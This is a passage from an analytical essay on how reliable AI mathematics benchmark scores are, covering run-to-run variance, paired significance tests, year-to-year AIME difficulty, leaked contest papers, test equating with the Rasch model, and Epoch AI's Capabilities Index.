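They describe the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, as 5 to 15 points. On the AIME it cannot be as high as 15, since the maximum for thirty independent right-or-wrong answers is 9.1 points. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs. In their main results, which use ten runs per model, the standard deviations on the AIME are mostly between 3 and 7 points and never above 8.9.

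Even the differences between runs of the same model are large compared with the gains researchers often report. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 28.7 per cent across repeated runs of the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. About one pair of runs in twenty would differ by more than 13 points with no change to the model.

The settings used to run a model also affect its score. Changing the temperature, which controls how readily a model chooses less likely words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely words, moved them by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2 per cent with one evaluation program and 17.7 per cent with another, but a second model scored 26.6 per cent with both.

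Running the same model on five computer clusters gave scores that differed by up to 8 points. Part of that may be chance. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of the five will typically be more than 4 points apart even if the choice of cluster has no effect.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models whose developers had claimed gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. All the models in this table started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and each score is the average of ten runs.

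| Model | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on several mathematics tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. The retest also confirmed larger gains from another method, training on worked solutions from stronger models. OpenThinker, for example, scored 18 to 19 points higher than its starting model on both exams.

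They may be too strict with some of the smaller gains. One of their charts compares the new models' scores with the range of single runs by the starting model, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. FastCuRL's average is ahead of the starting model's by 3.7 standard errors on the 2024 exam and 2.3 on the 2025 exam. Random variation in the models' answers would not easily explain leads this large, though these figures don't account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems.

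Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running a model at least ten times on a test as short as the AIME and reporting the standard deviation. Some researchers now report the standard deviation, but that alone doesn't settle whether a gain is real. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) reports that a new method raised Qwen3-14B's score on the 2025 AIME from 67.1 to 70.4 per cent, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 3.8 points, and calls its gains statistically significant. If these standard deviations describe single runs, a gain of 3.3 points would need about ten runs of each version to be significant, and the result would apply only to those thirty problems.

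### Paired tests and pooled contests

Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than these intervals suggest. If an exam happens to be easy, both scores rise, and the difference between them changes less than either score. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the models' results on each problem. Miller shows that pairing makes the comparison more precise whenever two models tend to miss the same problems, which they usually do.

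Wang calculated the benefit of pairing and averaging for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using models that solve about half of them. Comparing two overall scores from single runs can establish only differences of about 11 points or more. Either pairing or averaging many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. On a thirty-problem test, the same calculation gives about 26 points with neither technique and 5 to 9 with both. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for comparing similar models than for estimating one model's ability.

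A paired test needs the results for each problem, which many leaderboards do not publish. MathArena does, and Balunovic and colleagues use a paired test to work out the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. But their test again treats the four answers to a problem as separate observations. Grouping the answers by problem would widen the ranges.

Pooling several contests reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. On the 2025 AIME alone, GPT-5's score of 95 per cent was consistent with any rank from first to ninth, and GLM 4.5's 93.3 per cent with any from first to twelfth. When Balunovic and colleagues combined the AIME with three other contests, 130 problems in all, the ranges narrowed to first to fourth for GPT-5 and eighth to eleventh for GLM 4.5. The intervals around the leading models' average scores shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points on each side. Using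 Wang's pattern to correct for repeated answers would widen them to roughly 4 to 5.5 points, still narrower than for the AIME alone.

Pooling assumes that the contests measure much the same ability. Balunovic and colleagues report rank correlations above 80 per cent between the AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, and conclude that a single contest is generally representative. But their full results include many weak models, which would score below the strong ones on almost any mathematics test. Among the twelve models in their main table, the rank correlation between the AIME and CMIMC is only about 59 per cent. GLM 4.5 came second of the twelve on the AIME and ninth on CMIMC. One contest is therefore much less reliable for ranking the leading models than for separating strong models from weak ones.

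Balunovic and colleagues also point out that organisers use small contests to evaluate people. That works partly because students' scores differ widely, whereas the leading models' scores are often less than one problem apart.

### The smallest difference one AIME can detect

The sign test, a simple paired test, uses only the problems on which two models got different results. If the models are equally good, each is as likely as the other to do better on any of these problems. The chance that the same model does better on all of them is 6.25 per cent for five problems, just above the usual 5 per cent limit, and 3.1 per cent for six. For the difference to be statistically significant, one model must therefore do better on at least six problems, or at least eight if the other does better on one.

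With one answer per problem, a lead on six problems is a lead of 20 percentage points, so even a perfect score would not be significantly better than 27 out of 30. With four answers per problem, a model can be ahead by a single answer on each of the six, so a difference of 5 points may be enough if the other model isn't ahead on any problem. But GPT-5.5 scored 97 per cent on the 2026 AIME, which left only about four wrong answers, on at most four problems. Even a perfect score would not have been significantly better by this test.

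These are the smallest differences that could ever count as significant, and a test will often miss a real difference of that size. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the difference that a paired test would detect 80 per cent of the time:

detectable difference = 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the share of problems on which the two models get different results. The study found that typical comparisons on 200 questions could detect only differences of 8 to 10 points, while researchers in its field were reporting gains of 1 to 5. The table applies the formula to mathematics tests, assuming one answer per problem and a *d* of one fifth.

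| Test | Problems | Interval around a score of 90 per cent | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's AIME | 30 | ±10.7 | None |
| Two years' AIMEs | 60 | ±7.6 | 16 points |
| MathArena's four contests | 130 | ±5.2 | 11 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | ±2.6 | 6 points |
| GSM8K | About 1,300 | ±1.6 | 3 to 4 points |

For one year's AIME, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 23 points, but two models that differ on only a fifth of the problems can be at most 20 points apart. Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. That calculation contains an error, and the stated assumptions give about 727, which is still 24 years of AIME papers.

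Ranking models requires even more precision, because it involves many comparisons at once. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the results of nine models on MMLU, which has more than 10,000 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for the 36 possible pairs of models.

When models solve some of a test's problems and miss others, chance matters as much on a hard test as on any other. The difficulty of guessing an AIME answer therefore doesn't make up for the test's short length. Wang accepts that a single success can be convincing when a model solves an important open problem that nobody expected it to solve. Interviewers can learn a lot from a few hard questions because they examine how a candidate reached the answer, whereas an AIME score reflects only the final answers.

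Evaluators lose all the benefit of pairing if they test one model only on the 2025 AIME and another only on the 2026 AIME. Based on Miller's formula and Wang's pattern, the smallest difference they can then detect is about 17 points with four answers per problem and scores near 90 per cent, even if the two exams are equally hard.

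## Is one year's exam as hard as the next?

There is no guarantee that two years' exams are equally hard. The average number of problems that students solve on the AIME, out of fifteen, has changed a good deal within a few years:

| Year | AIME I | AIME II |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.88 | 6.47 |
| 2020 | 5.70 | 6.13 |
| 2021 | 5.44 | 5.42 |
| 2022 | 4.82 | 4.40 |
| 2023 | 4.28 | 4.40 |
| 2024 | 5.89 | 5.45 |
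| 2025 | 6.16 | 6.24 |
| 2026 | 6.26 | 6.55 |

The 2026 AIME II average was 2.27 problems, or 15 percentage points, higher than the 2023 AIME I average. If the whole difference came from an easier exam, a model that performs like an average participant would have gained 15 points without improving. But the 2026 students may also have been stronger or better prepared, and some may have seen the problems early. The averages don't show which explanation is right, and the MAA has little need to find out, because it only has to rank students who enter in the same year.

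### How the MAA ranks students within a year

Up to the 2025–26 competition year, the MAA decided how many AMC points a student needed for the AIME after seeing the results. It invited at least the top 2.5 per cent on the AMC 10 and the top 5 per cent on the AMC 12, with cutoffs that depended on the difficulty of each exam, according to the MAA. The mathematics education organisation Areteem lists the thresholds for the 2025 contests:

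| 2025 exam | Needed for the AIME | Top 5 per cent | Top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10A | 105 | 112.5 | 136.5 |
| AMC 10B | 99 | 105 | 133.5 |
| AMC 12A | 96 | 127.5 | 150 |
| AMC 12B | 100.5 | 127.5 | 145.5 |

A student with 97.5 points would have qualified on the AMC 12A but not on the 12B. The cutoffs for the two AMC 10 papers differed by 6 points, the value of one question.

Differences between versions also affect the USAMO index, which adds 20 points for each correct AIME answer to a student's AMC 12 score. In 2026 a student with 120 points on the AMC 12 and 9 correct answers on the AIME had an index of 300. On an AIME II that was one problem harder, the same student would have had an index of 280. The MAA therefore allows for separate cutoffs for different versions "if there are significant differences in score distributions". It did not publish the cutoffs in 2026. The MAA's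 *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) gives only the share of AIME participants it invited, about the top 11 per cent.

The MAA also writes that its committees "calibrate the difficulty level for the 6 competitions each year", presumably the two versions each of the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. It doesn't explain how, and its older statistics show that scores could still differ quite a lot between versions. According to the MAA's *2010 AIME I*, the 3,618 students who took that paper solved 4.12 problems on average. The MAA's *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants* gives an average of 4.92 for 6,528 students. If the composite combines only the AIME I and AIME II, students who took the AIME II must have averaged about 5.9, nearly two problems more than those who took the AIME I.

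Even within one year, a difference in average scores does not prove that one version was easier. On the 2005 AMC 12, students averaged 78.7 on version A and 83.4 on version B, according to the MAA. Girls and boys both did better on B, so the ratio of girls to boys does not explain the gap. But nearly twice as many students took A, and B may have attracted a stronger group.

### Why a threshold is not a constant standard

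A threshold marks a position in one year's ranking. It falls if the paper is harder, but it can also fall because more beginners enter, or rise because students have prepared better. Areteem's figures for the AMC 12A show how misleading a single threshold can be:

| AMC 12A | Needed for the AIME | Top 5 per cent | Top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 87 | 100.5 | 123 |
| Spring 2021 | 93 | 114 | 133.5 |
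| Autumn 2021 | 91.5 | 111 | 130.5 |
| 2022 | 85.5 | 106.5 | 126 |
| 2023 | 85.5 | 112.5 | 136.5 |
| 2024 | 85.5 | 111 | 135 |
| 2025 | 96 | 127.5 | 150 |

The AIME cutoff was the same in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that the two AMC papers were equally hard. But the score needed for the top 1 per cent rose by 10.5 points, nearly two questions, which suggests that the 2023 paper was easier or that the best students did better for some other reason.

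The MAA has also changed the rule behind the cutoff several times. In 2016 it set the AMC 12B cutoff at 106.5, although its website had promised a place to anyone with 100 points, according to the petition *Change the AMC 12B cutoff to 100*. In 2020 it separated the AIME cutoff from the cutoff for the top 5 per cent award, as Areteem reported at the time. The gap between the two cutoffs on the AMC 12A has since grown from 13.5 to 31.5 points. The AMC 10A cutoff was 117 in 2011, according to the MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions 2011 AMC 10 A Results*, and 105 in 2025. Because the MAA was also inviting students under a different rule, this drop does not mean that the paper became two questions harder.

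The MAA has fixed the AIME qualifying cutoffs for 2026–27 at 100 points on the AMC 10 and 85 on the AMC 12. A fixed cutoff does not keep the standard constant, because more students will qualify after an easy AMC. The average AIME score may then fall even if the AIME is no harder than before.

### Students as a yardstick for models

Balunovic and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the 2024 AIME, and used students' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty between exams. If students at a given rank, such as the top 1 per cent, score lower on one exam than on another, this method treats that exam as harder for models too.

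Whether one year's exam looks easier than another's can depend on which students are compared. In 2023 the average AIME score was about 4.3 and the top 1 per cent began at 13 problems, according to *Math Competition Performance 2022 2023 Roundup*, a summary of results by the tutoring company Pengi. In 2025 the average was about 6.2, but the figure Balunovic and colleagues give for the top 1 per cent works out to 12.7 problems. The 2025 exam therefore looks almost two problems easier for the average student but no easier for the best students.

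Balunovic and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the two exams at many points in the ranking, which matches strong models with strong students. But the estimate for the top of the ranking depends on very few students. On the 2010 AIME I, for example, only 40 solved 13 or more problems, so a few who had seen the answers could shift the estimate a lot.

### What is known about leaked papers

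Leaks of the AMC exams have been reported, particularly for 2023 and 2025. El Estoque, a high-school newspaper in California, reports that the 2023 exams leaked online and that thousands of students circulated them before the test. Javeri (2026), in *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning*, writes that sellers openly offered advance copies of the 2025 exams on RedNote, WeChat, Discord and Reddit. Tatler, the student newspaper of Lakeside School in Seattle, reviewed more than 300 messages from sellers and found that some had obtained papers by registering as proctors, who supervise the exam.

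There is good evidence that some students cheated. An MAA spokesperson told Tatler that the association had confirmed violations, disqualified students and banned some for life. Tatler also verified that someone had posted the 2026 AIME II online nearly five hours before the exam window opened. Citing MAA data, it reports more than 250 perfect scores on the 2025 AMC 12A, compared with a previous high of 46. Random Math's *2025–26 AIME Qualifying Thresholds Released* lists the threshold for the top 1 per cent as 150 out of 150, so the exam could no longer separate its best students, much as a saturated benchmark cannot separate the best models.

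It is not known how many students cheated or how they affected the thresholds. The MAA does not disclose how many cases it found. Tatler estimates the market for leaked exams at $300,000 or more, but it based this partly on reviews on the sellers' own servers, and sellers have an interest in looking successful. Tatler also reports that the AMC 12 cutoff for the AIME rose by nearly 20 points in 2025. Areteem's figures show smaller increases: 10.5 points on the 12A and 12 on the 12B.

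Score patterns offer some support for the allegations. A student campaigner told El Estoque that average and median scores had changed little between 2018 and 2023 while very high scores had become more common, but added that this "isn't definitive evidence". Areteem's figures fit that account for 2023, when the threshold for the top 1 per cent rose by 10.5 to 21 points on all four exams.

The pattern in 2025 is less clear. The same threshold rose by 15 points on the AMC 12A and 6 on the 12B, but by only 4.5 on the 10A, and it fell by 1.5 on the 10B. Tatler reports that the AMC 10 leaked as well, so to explain this pattern, leaks would need to have affected the older students' exam much more. That is possible, since the AMC 12 may matter more for university applications, but the 12A may also have been easy.

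AI could make leaks more damaging, because someone with a stolen paper no longer needs a strong mathematician to solve it. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, doubts that AI has affected supervised contests much and writes that results there are more or less unchanged. Bradford's exception is Canada's Repêchage, a take-home test that offers a route to the national olympiad team. Its cutoff reached a perfect score for the first time, and the organisers discontinued it over concerns about cheating. Bradford, a high-school student in New York, relies mainly on personal observation. Supervision also does little to prevent cheating if the people selling the answers are registered as proctors.

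### How leaks would distort the comparison

Suppose the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams are equally hard, and honest students at a given rank solve 9 problems on each. A model that solves 9 problems on the 2025 exam should also solve 9 on the 2024 exam, unless it has memorised some of the answers.

If leaks raise those students' 2024 scores to 10, the evaluator will think the 2024 exam was easier and expect the model to solve 10 problems on it. This hides contamination, because a model that solves 9 unaided and one more from memory will match the expected score. If leaks instead raise the students' 2025 scores by one problem throughout the ranking, the evaluator will expect the model to solve only 8 problems on the 2024 exam. This exaggerates contamination, so even a model that solves 9 unaided will appear contaminated.

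A leaked AMC, unlike a leaked AIME, can make the AIME look harder than it was, because students who buy AMC answers may qualify for the AIME and then do badly on it. The 2023 AMC leak came a few months before the 2024 AIME. If the leak lowered students' scores on that exam, Balunovic and colleagues expected too little of the models and overestimated contamination.

The error is probably too small to overturn their result. The average score across both exam papers rose from about 5.7 problems in 2024 to 6.2 in 2025. If the exams were equally hard and the whole increase came from leaks and changes in who took part, the estimated effect of contamination on a model near the student average would be about half a problem, or 3.5 percentage points, too high. Many models beat their expected 2024 scores by 10 to 20 points, so most of the gap would remain.

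The students' average would have to be off by 1.5 problems to remove a 10-point gap. For leaks to have raised the 2025 AIME average by that much, about one student in six would have had to go from 6 correct answers to 15. The top 1 per cent would then have had perfect scores, but Balunovic and colleagues put their scores between 12 and 13. Students who bought leaked problems could have missed some on purpose to avoid suspicion, but there is no report of cheating on that scale in the 2025 AIME.

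Comparisons with the best students are much easier to distort than comparisons with the average student. With about 6,000 participants, the top 1 per cent is 60 people. If 60 students used leaked answers to go from 6 problems to 15, the average would rise by less than a tenth of a problem, but the threshold for the top 1 per cent would rise to a perfect score. A model that had beaten the best honest students could then, at most, match the top 1 per cent.

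This is a particular concern for 2026, because the AIME II leaked before the exam. Its average was 0.29 problems higher than the AIME I average, which is well within the usual range, but a leak could have inflated the top scores without noticeably changing the average. If it did, the 2026 exam looks easier for the strongest participants than it really was, and an evaluator who adjusted for this would underestimate how much models had improved since 2025.

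The MAA is tightening security for the 2027 AIME by holding it at Pearson testing centres. It is also dropping the alternate AIME II, splitting the exam into two 90-minute halves and charging an $85 fee. Students' scores should become more trustworthy, but they will be harder to compare with earlier years because the conditions and the mix of participants will change. If there is only one paper, evaluators will have fifteen new problems instead of thirty.

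### Expert ratings of difficulty

Expert ratings can be used to judge difficulty without relying on one year's student scores. Epoch AI combined a ten-point scale from AoPS, which covers many competitions, with Evan Chen's Math Olympiad Hardness Scale. Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, rates individual problems from the USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Epoch AI used his ratings to divide the olympiad problems among levels 7 to 9 of the combined scale, then compared models' results at each level, mostly using MathArena's data from 2025 contests.

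| Rating | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME problems 1 to 13 | Several models above 95 per cent at each level |
| 6 | AIME problems 14 and 15 | GPT-5, 69 per cent |
| 7 | Easier olympiad problems | Experimental models solved all three on the 2025 IMO |
| 8 | Harder olympiad problems | Experimental models solved both on the 2025 IMO |
| 9 | Hardest olympiad problems | No model solved either of the two |

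The ratings broadly match how often models fail. They also help explain why the AIME stopped distinguishing between the best models, which by then often got only the last two problems on each paper wrong. GPT-5 scored 69 per cent at level 6, or 11 correct answers out of 16 (four attempts at each of four problems). It scored 95 per cent on the 2025 AIME as a whole, or 6 wrong answers out of 120, so 5 of its 6 errors came from those four problems.

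GPT-5 solved each of the four problems at least once, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that the model was unreliable rather than incapable. On the harder half of the HMMT, which AoPS rates at 5.5 to 6, it scored 78 per cent and solved 14 of the 15 problems at least once.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its samples are small, especially at the highest levels. To enlarge them, it gave Google's public Deep Think model two problems from the 2024 IMO, one rated level 8 and one level 9. The model failed all ten attempts at each, although a stronger experimental version had solved both level 8 problems on the 2025 IMO. Models have advanced since then, and Bradford wrote in November 2026 that there was a "solid argument" that AI had solved the IMO.

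A more basic limitation is that the scale can't show whether one year's AIME was harder than another's. AoPS rates AIME problems by their position on the paper, so problem 14 receives a 6 whether it was unusually easy or unusually hard that year. On Epoch AI's version of the scale, every AIME paper has the same average rating, about 3.9. The scale can still show that the USAMO is harder than the AIME.

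Chen's ratings do not have this limitation, because they apply to individual problems. If experts rated each AIME problem in the same way, without knowing how students or models had done on it, evaluators could compare the difficulty of two years' papers even after a leak. But the ratings would reflect difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for models.

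## How can scores from different years be put on one scale?

Organisations that run large school and admissions tests adjust scores for the difficulty of each edition, a practice called equating. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, consider it essential for any programme that keeps producing new editions of a test and expects the scores to keep their meaning. The MAA can do without equating because it only ranks students within a year, but AI evaluators need something like it to measure how much models improved between one AIME and the next.

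A change in the average score, like the AIME's rise since 2023, can come from an easier test or from stronger students. To separate the two, testers need something that stayed the same, either the test-takers or some of the questions. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes methods of both kinds.

### Matching averages and percentiles

If the same students average 72 on one 100-item paper and 77 on another, the second paper is 5 points easier for them. Half the students should take the papers in the opposite order, because tiredness or practice may affect their scores on whichever paper they take second. If students don't have time for both, testers can hand out the two papers alternately in the same room, so that the two groups differ only by chance.

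If the average score is 5 points higher on the easier paper, mean equating, the simplest adjustment, subtracts 5 points from every score on that paper. But a paper can be easier than another for weak students and harder for strong ones. Equipercentile equating allows for this by matching percentiles instead of averages. If 10 per cent of students reach 12 points on one paper and 10 per cent reach 13 on the other, a 12 on the first counts as a 13 on the second.

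The search for memorised answers to the 2024 AIME also matched percentiles, but with different students each year.

### Repeating some of the items

When different groups take different papers, testers usually repeat some items, called anchor items, in both. In Kolen's example, group A averages 72 on the old paper and group B averages 77 on the new one. On the twenty anchor items, group A gets 65 per cent right and group B gets 75 per cent. Group B's lead is 10 points on the anchor items but only 5 on the full papers, which suggests that the new paper is about 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning is simplified and that a full equating method might reach the opposite conclusion.

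The anchor items must also resemble the whole test. Suppose group A solves 70 per cent of geometry problems and 80 per cent of algebra problems, and group B has the opposite rates. On a test with equal numbers of each, both groups average 75 per cent. But if three quarters of the anchor items are geometry, group B appears 5 points better. *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, notes that the method assumes the anchor items account for all differences in ability between the groups.

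That assumption is hard to defend for AI models once the anchor items are public. Suppose group A is older models and group B is newer ones, and the newer models did better on the anchor items only because they had memorised them. The two groups are then equally able, so the evaluator should subtract 5 points from the newer models' scores to make the two groups' scores match. Instead, the evaluator adds 5 points because the newer models' paper seems harder, and so overstates progress by 10 points.

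Keeping the anchor items secret would help. Kolen points out that a testing programme can put them in a separate, unscored section and still publish every scored item. An AI evaluator could likewise run a private set of problems on every model alongside each year's AIME. But outsiders could not check the private problems for errors or repeat the calculation, an objection critics also raise against FrontierMath. The problems would also become less secret over time, because evaluators would have to send them to the developer's servers to test any model that runs only there.

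The AIME has no anchor items at all, since every problem is new each year.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory, the method that exposed faulty questions in a version of GSM8K, gives ability and difficulty separate numbers. Georg Rasch proposed one of its simplest versions in 1960, as Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, recounts:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

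Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The test-taker's chance of solving the item depends only on the difference between them, and is 50 per cent when they are equal.

A model of ability 1.5 solves 82 per cent of items of difficulty 0 and 73 per cent of items of difficulty 0.5. If item difficulty rises from 0 in one year's paper to 0.5 in the next, the model's score falls by 9 points with no change in ability. The same change lowers the score of a model of ability 0 by about 12 points and that of a model of ability 4 by only about 1. Adding the same number of points to every model's score therefore cannot correct for a harder paper.

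The formula can put two papers on one scale only if they have something in common, such as models that took both. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. If no model took both papers, the evaluator would get two separate scales and couldn't tell how to convert one to the other.

### Older models as common test-takers

Evaluators can give the same AI models both papers without worrying about the order, because a stored model stays the same between exams. School testers lack this advantage, since students can learn between exams, get tired or remember the first paper while taking the second.

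Suppose several older models average 50 per cent on the first paper and 40 per cent on the second, and a new model scores 90 per cent on the second. What would it have scored on the first? If all the items on a paper are equally hard, the Rasch formula gives the answer in three steps:

1. Inverting the formula turns a score *s* into ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), the gap between ability and difficulty. For the older models, this is 0 on the first paper and −0.41 on the second, so the second paper is 0.41 harder.
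2. For the new model's 90 per cent on the second paper, the gap is 2.20.
3. On the easier first paper the gap would be 2.20 + 0.41 = 2.61, which corresponds to a score of about 93 per cent.

Mean equating would have added 10 points and given the new model a perfect score. It would also have turned a score of 95 per cent into an impossible 105 per cent.

Real AIME problems vary a lot in difficulty, which changes the result a little. If each paper had equal numbers of problems at five difficulty levels, evenly spaced from 3 below the paper's average to 3 above, the new model's 90 per cent would correspond to about 95 per cent on the first paper.

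The link works only if the older models have seen neither paper. Suppose they could solve 40 per cent of each paper without memorised answers, but memorisation raised their average on the first to 50. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the second paper was harder and raise every new model's score to compensate. To link the 2025 and 2026 AIMEs, the older models should therefore date from before February 2025.

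The models must also still be available. Developers withdraw old models from their services, so downloadable ones are safer. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview would be suitable. It came out before the 2025 exam, anyone can download it, and it solved about a third of that exam's problems, which leaves room for its score to rise or fall.

Randomness in the answers is a fairly small problem. If ten older models each answered every problem four times, the difference between their averages on the two papers would have a standard error of at most about 2 points. In the example above, an error of that size would change the converted score of 93 per cent by only half a point. But errors build up over a chain of yearly links. After four links with independent errors of the same size, the total error is typically twice that of a single link.

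A bigger worry is that the equating formula may depend on which models the evaluator uses. Dorans and Holland (2000) explain in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* that an equating formula should, by definition, be the same for every group of test-takers. Older models that answer immediately and newer ones that reason at length may struggle with different problems. An evaluator can check by calculating the formula separately for each kind of model and comparing the results.

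Published AIME scores show that two such links can give opposite results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.7 per cent on the 2024 and 2025 papers and 90.6 on the 2026 AIME I, which implies that the newer paper was 1.1 units harder. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 84.6 per cent on the older papers and 92.7 on the newer one, which implies that it was 0.8 units easier. Both links are very rough. Different evaluators ran the two tests, both models came out after the 2025 exam and may have trained on it, and their scores were close to the maximum, where even a careful link gives little information.

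### Why linking fails near a perfect score

In the Rasch formula, the precision of an ability estimate depends on how uncertain each answer was beforehand:

SE(*θ*) = 1 / √( sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all items )

Test designers call *p*(1 − *p*) an item's information, where *p* is the test-taker's chance of solving the item. It is largest when *p* is one half, and an item that the test-taker will almost certainly solve adds almost no information. In a comment on *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader notes that testers plot this information at each level of ability to see where an item is useful.

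The table applies the formula to thirty items of difficulty 0, with one answer to each.

| Ability | Expected score | Standard error of ability | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.37 | Almost none |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.47 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.86 | 23% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.2 | 82% |

The standard error is six times as large at ability 5 as at ability 0. A model at ability 5 misses about one problem in 150, so it will usually get a perfect score on a thirty-problem paper. A model at ability 3 also gets a perfect score almost a quarter of the time. After a perfect score, the Rasch formula gives no finite estimate of ability, because a higher value always fits the result slightly better.

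This limits what linking can do for the AIME. Older models' scores could show how hard the 2026 paper was relative to the 2025 one, which would help compare models that solve about half the problems. But linking would not show how much the leading models had improved, since they solve all or nearly all of the 2026 problems. Measuring those models requires harder problems. Thirty problems of difficulty 5 would bring the standard error for a model of ability 5 back down to 0.37.

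### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets around the ceiling by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability value, even if two models have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which uses a close relative of the Rasch formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

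Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* describes how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Whole benchmarks take the place of single items.

Scores from models tested on several benchmarks show how the benchmarks differ in difficulty. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 78 per cent on the OTIS Mock AIME and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. Many pairs of scores like this show how much harder FrontierMath is, so a model tested on only one of the two can still go on the same scale.

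Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to connect the tests. They then estimated the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4o had an estimated capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 had 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

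Epoch AI has since changed the calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks. It also uses a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the scale now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included, which excludes models tested only on benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for them.

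Two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope means. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Benchmark | Slope | Score at ECI 140 | Score at ECI 150 | ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | About 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but it also saturates sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would take about a year to climb from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on WeirdML.

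The index can show whether models kept improving after their AIME scores stopped rising, but it does not make AIME papers comparable with one another. The original study's benchmarks include no official AIME paper, and the study treats the OTIS Mock AIMEs of 2024 and 2025 as one test with one difficulty.

### How well the index holds up

To test their results, Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and the estimated yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 per cent of cases. Using another benchmark to fix the scale changed little, and a straight line with cut-offs at 0 and 100 per cent fitted the scores as well as the curve did.

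They also compared their capability values with the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. They fitted the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability values explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Single benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62 per cent.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers tune their models to popular tests. They calculated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from benchmarks that they don't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. This is weak evidence against tuning, since the comparison used only nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks. Epoch AI still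 lists tuning as a limitation, and sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do more of it.

Differences between closely ranked models can also be too small to trust. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7, with a 90 per cent interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so the models' order is uncertain. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them.

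The calculation also depends on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues accept this drawback of using average scores because many evaluators don't publish results for each question.

Any such index needs enough overlap between its tests. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has built its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It uses the same basic method as Epoch AI's index, but the two indexes' values are not comparable because too few results connect the internal and public benchmarks.

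### Can one number describe ability?

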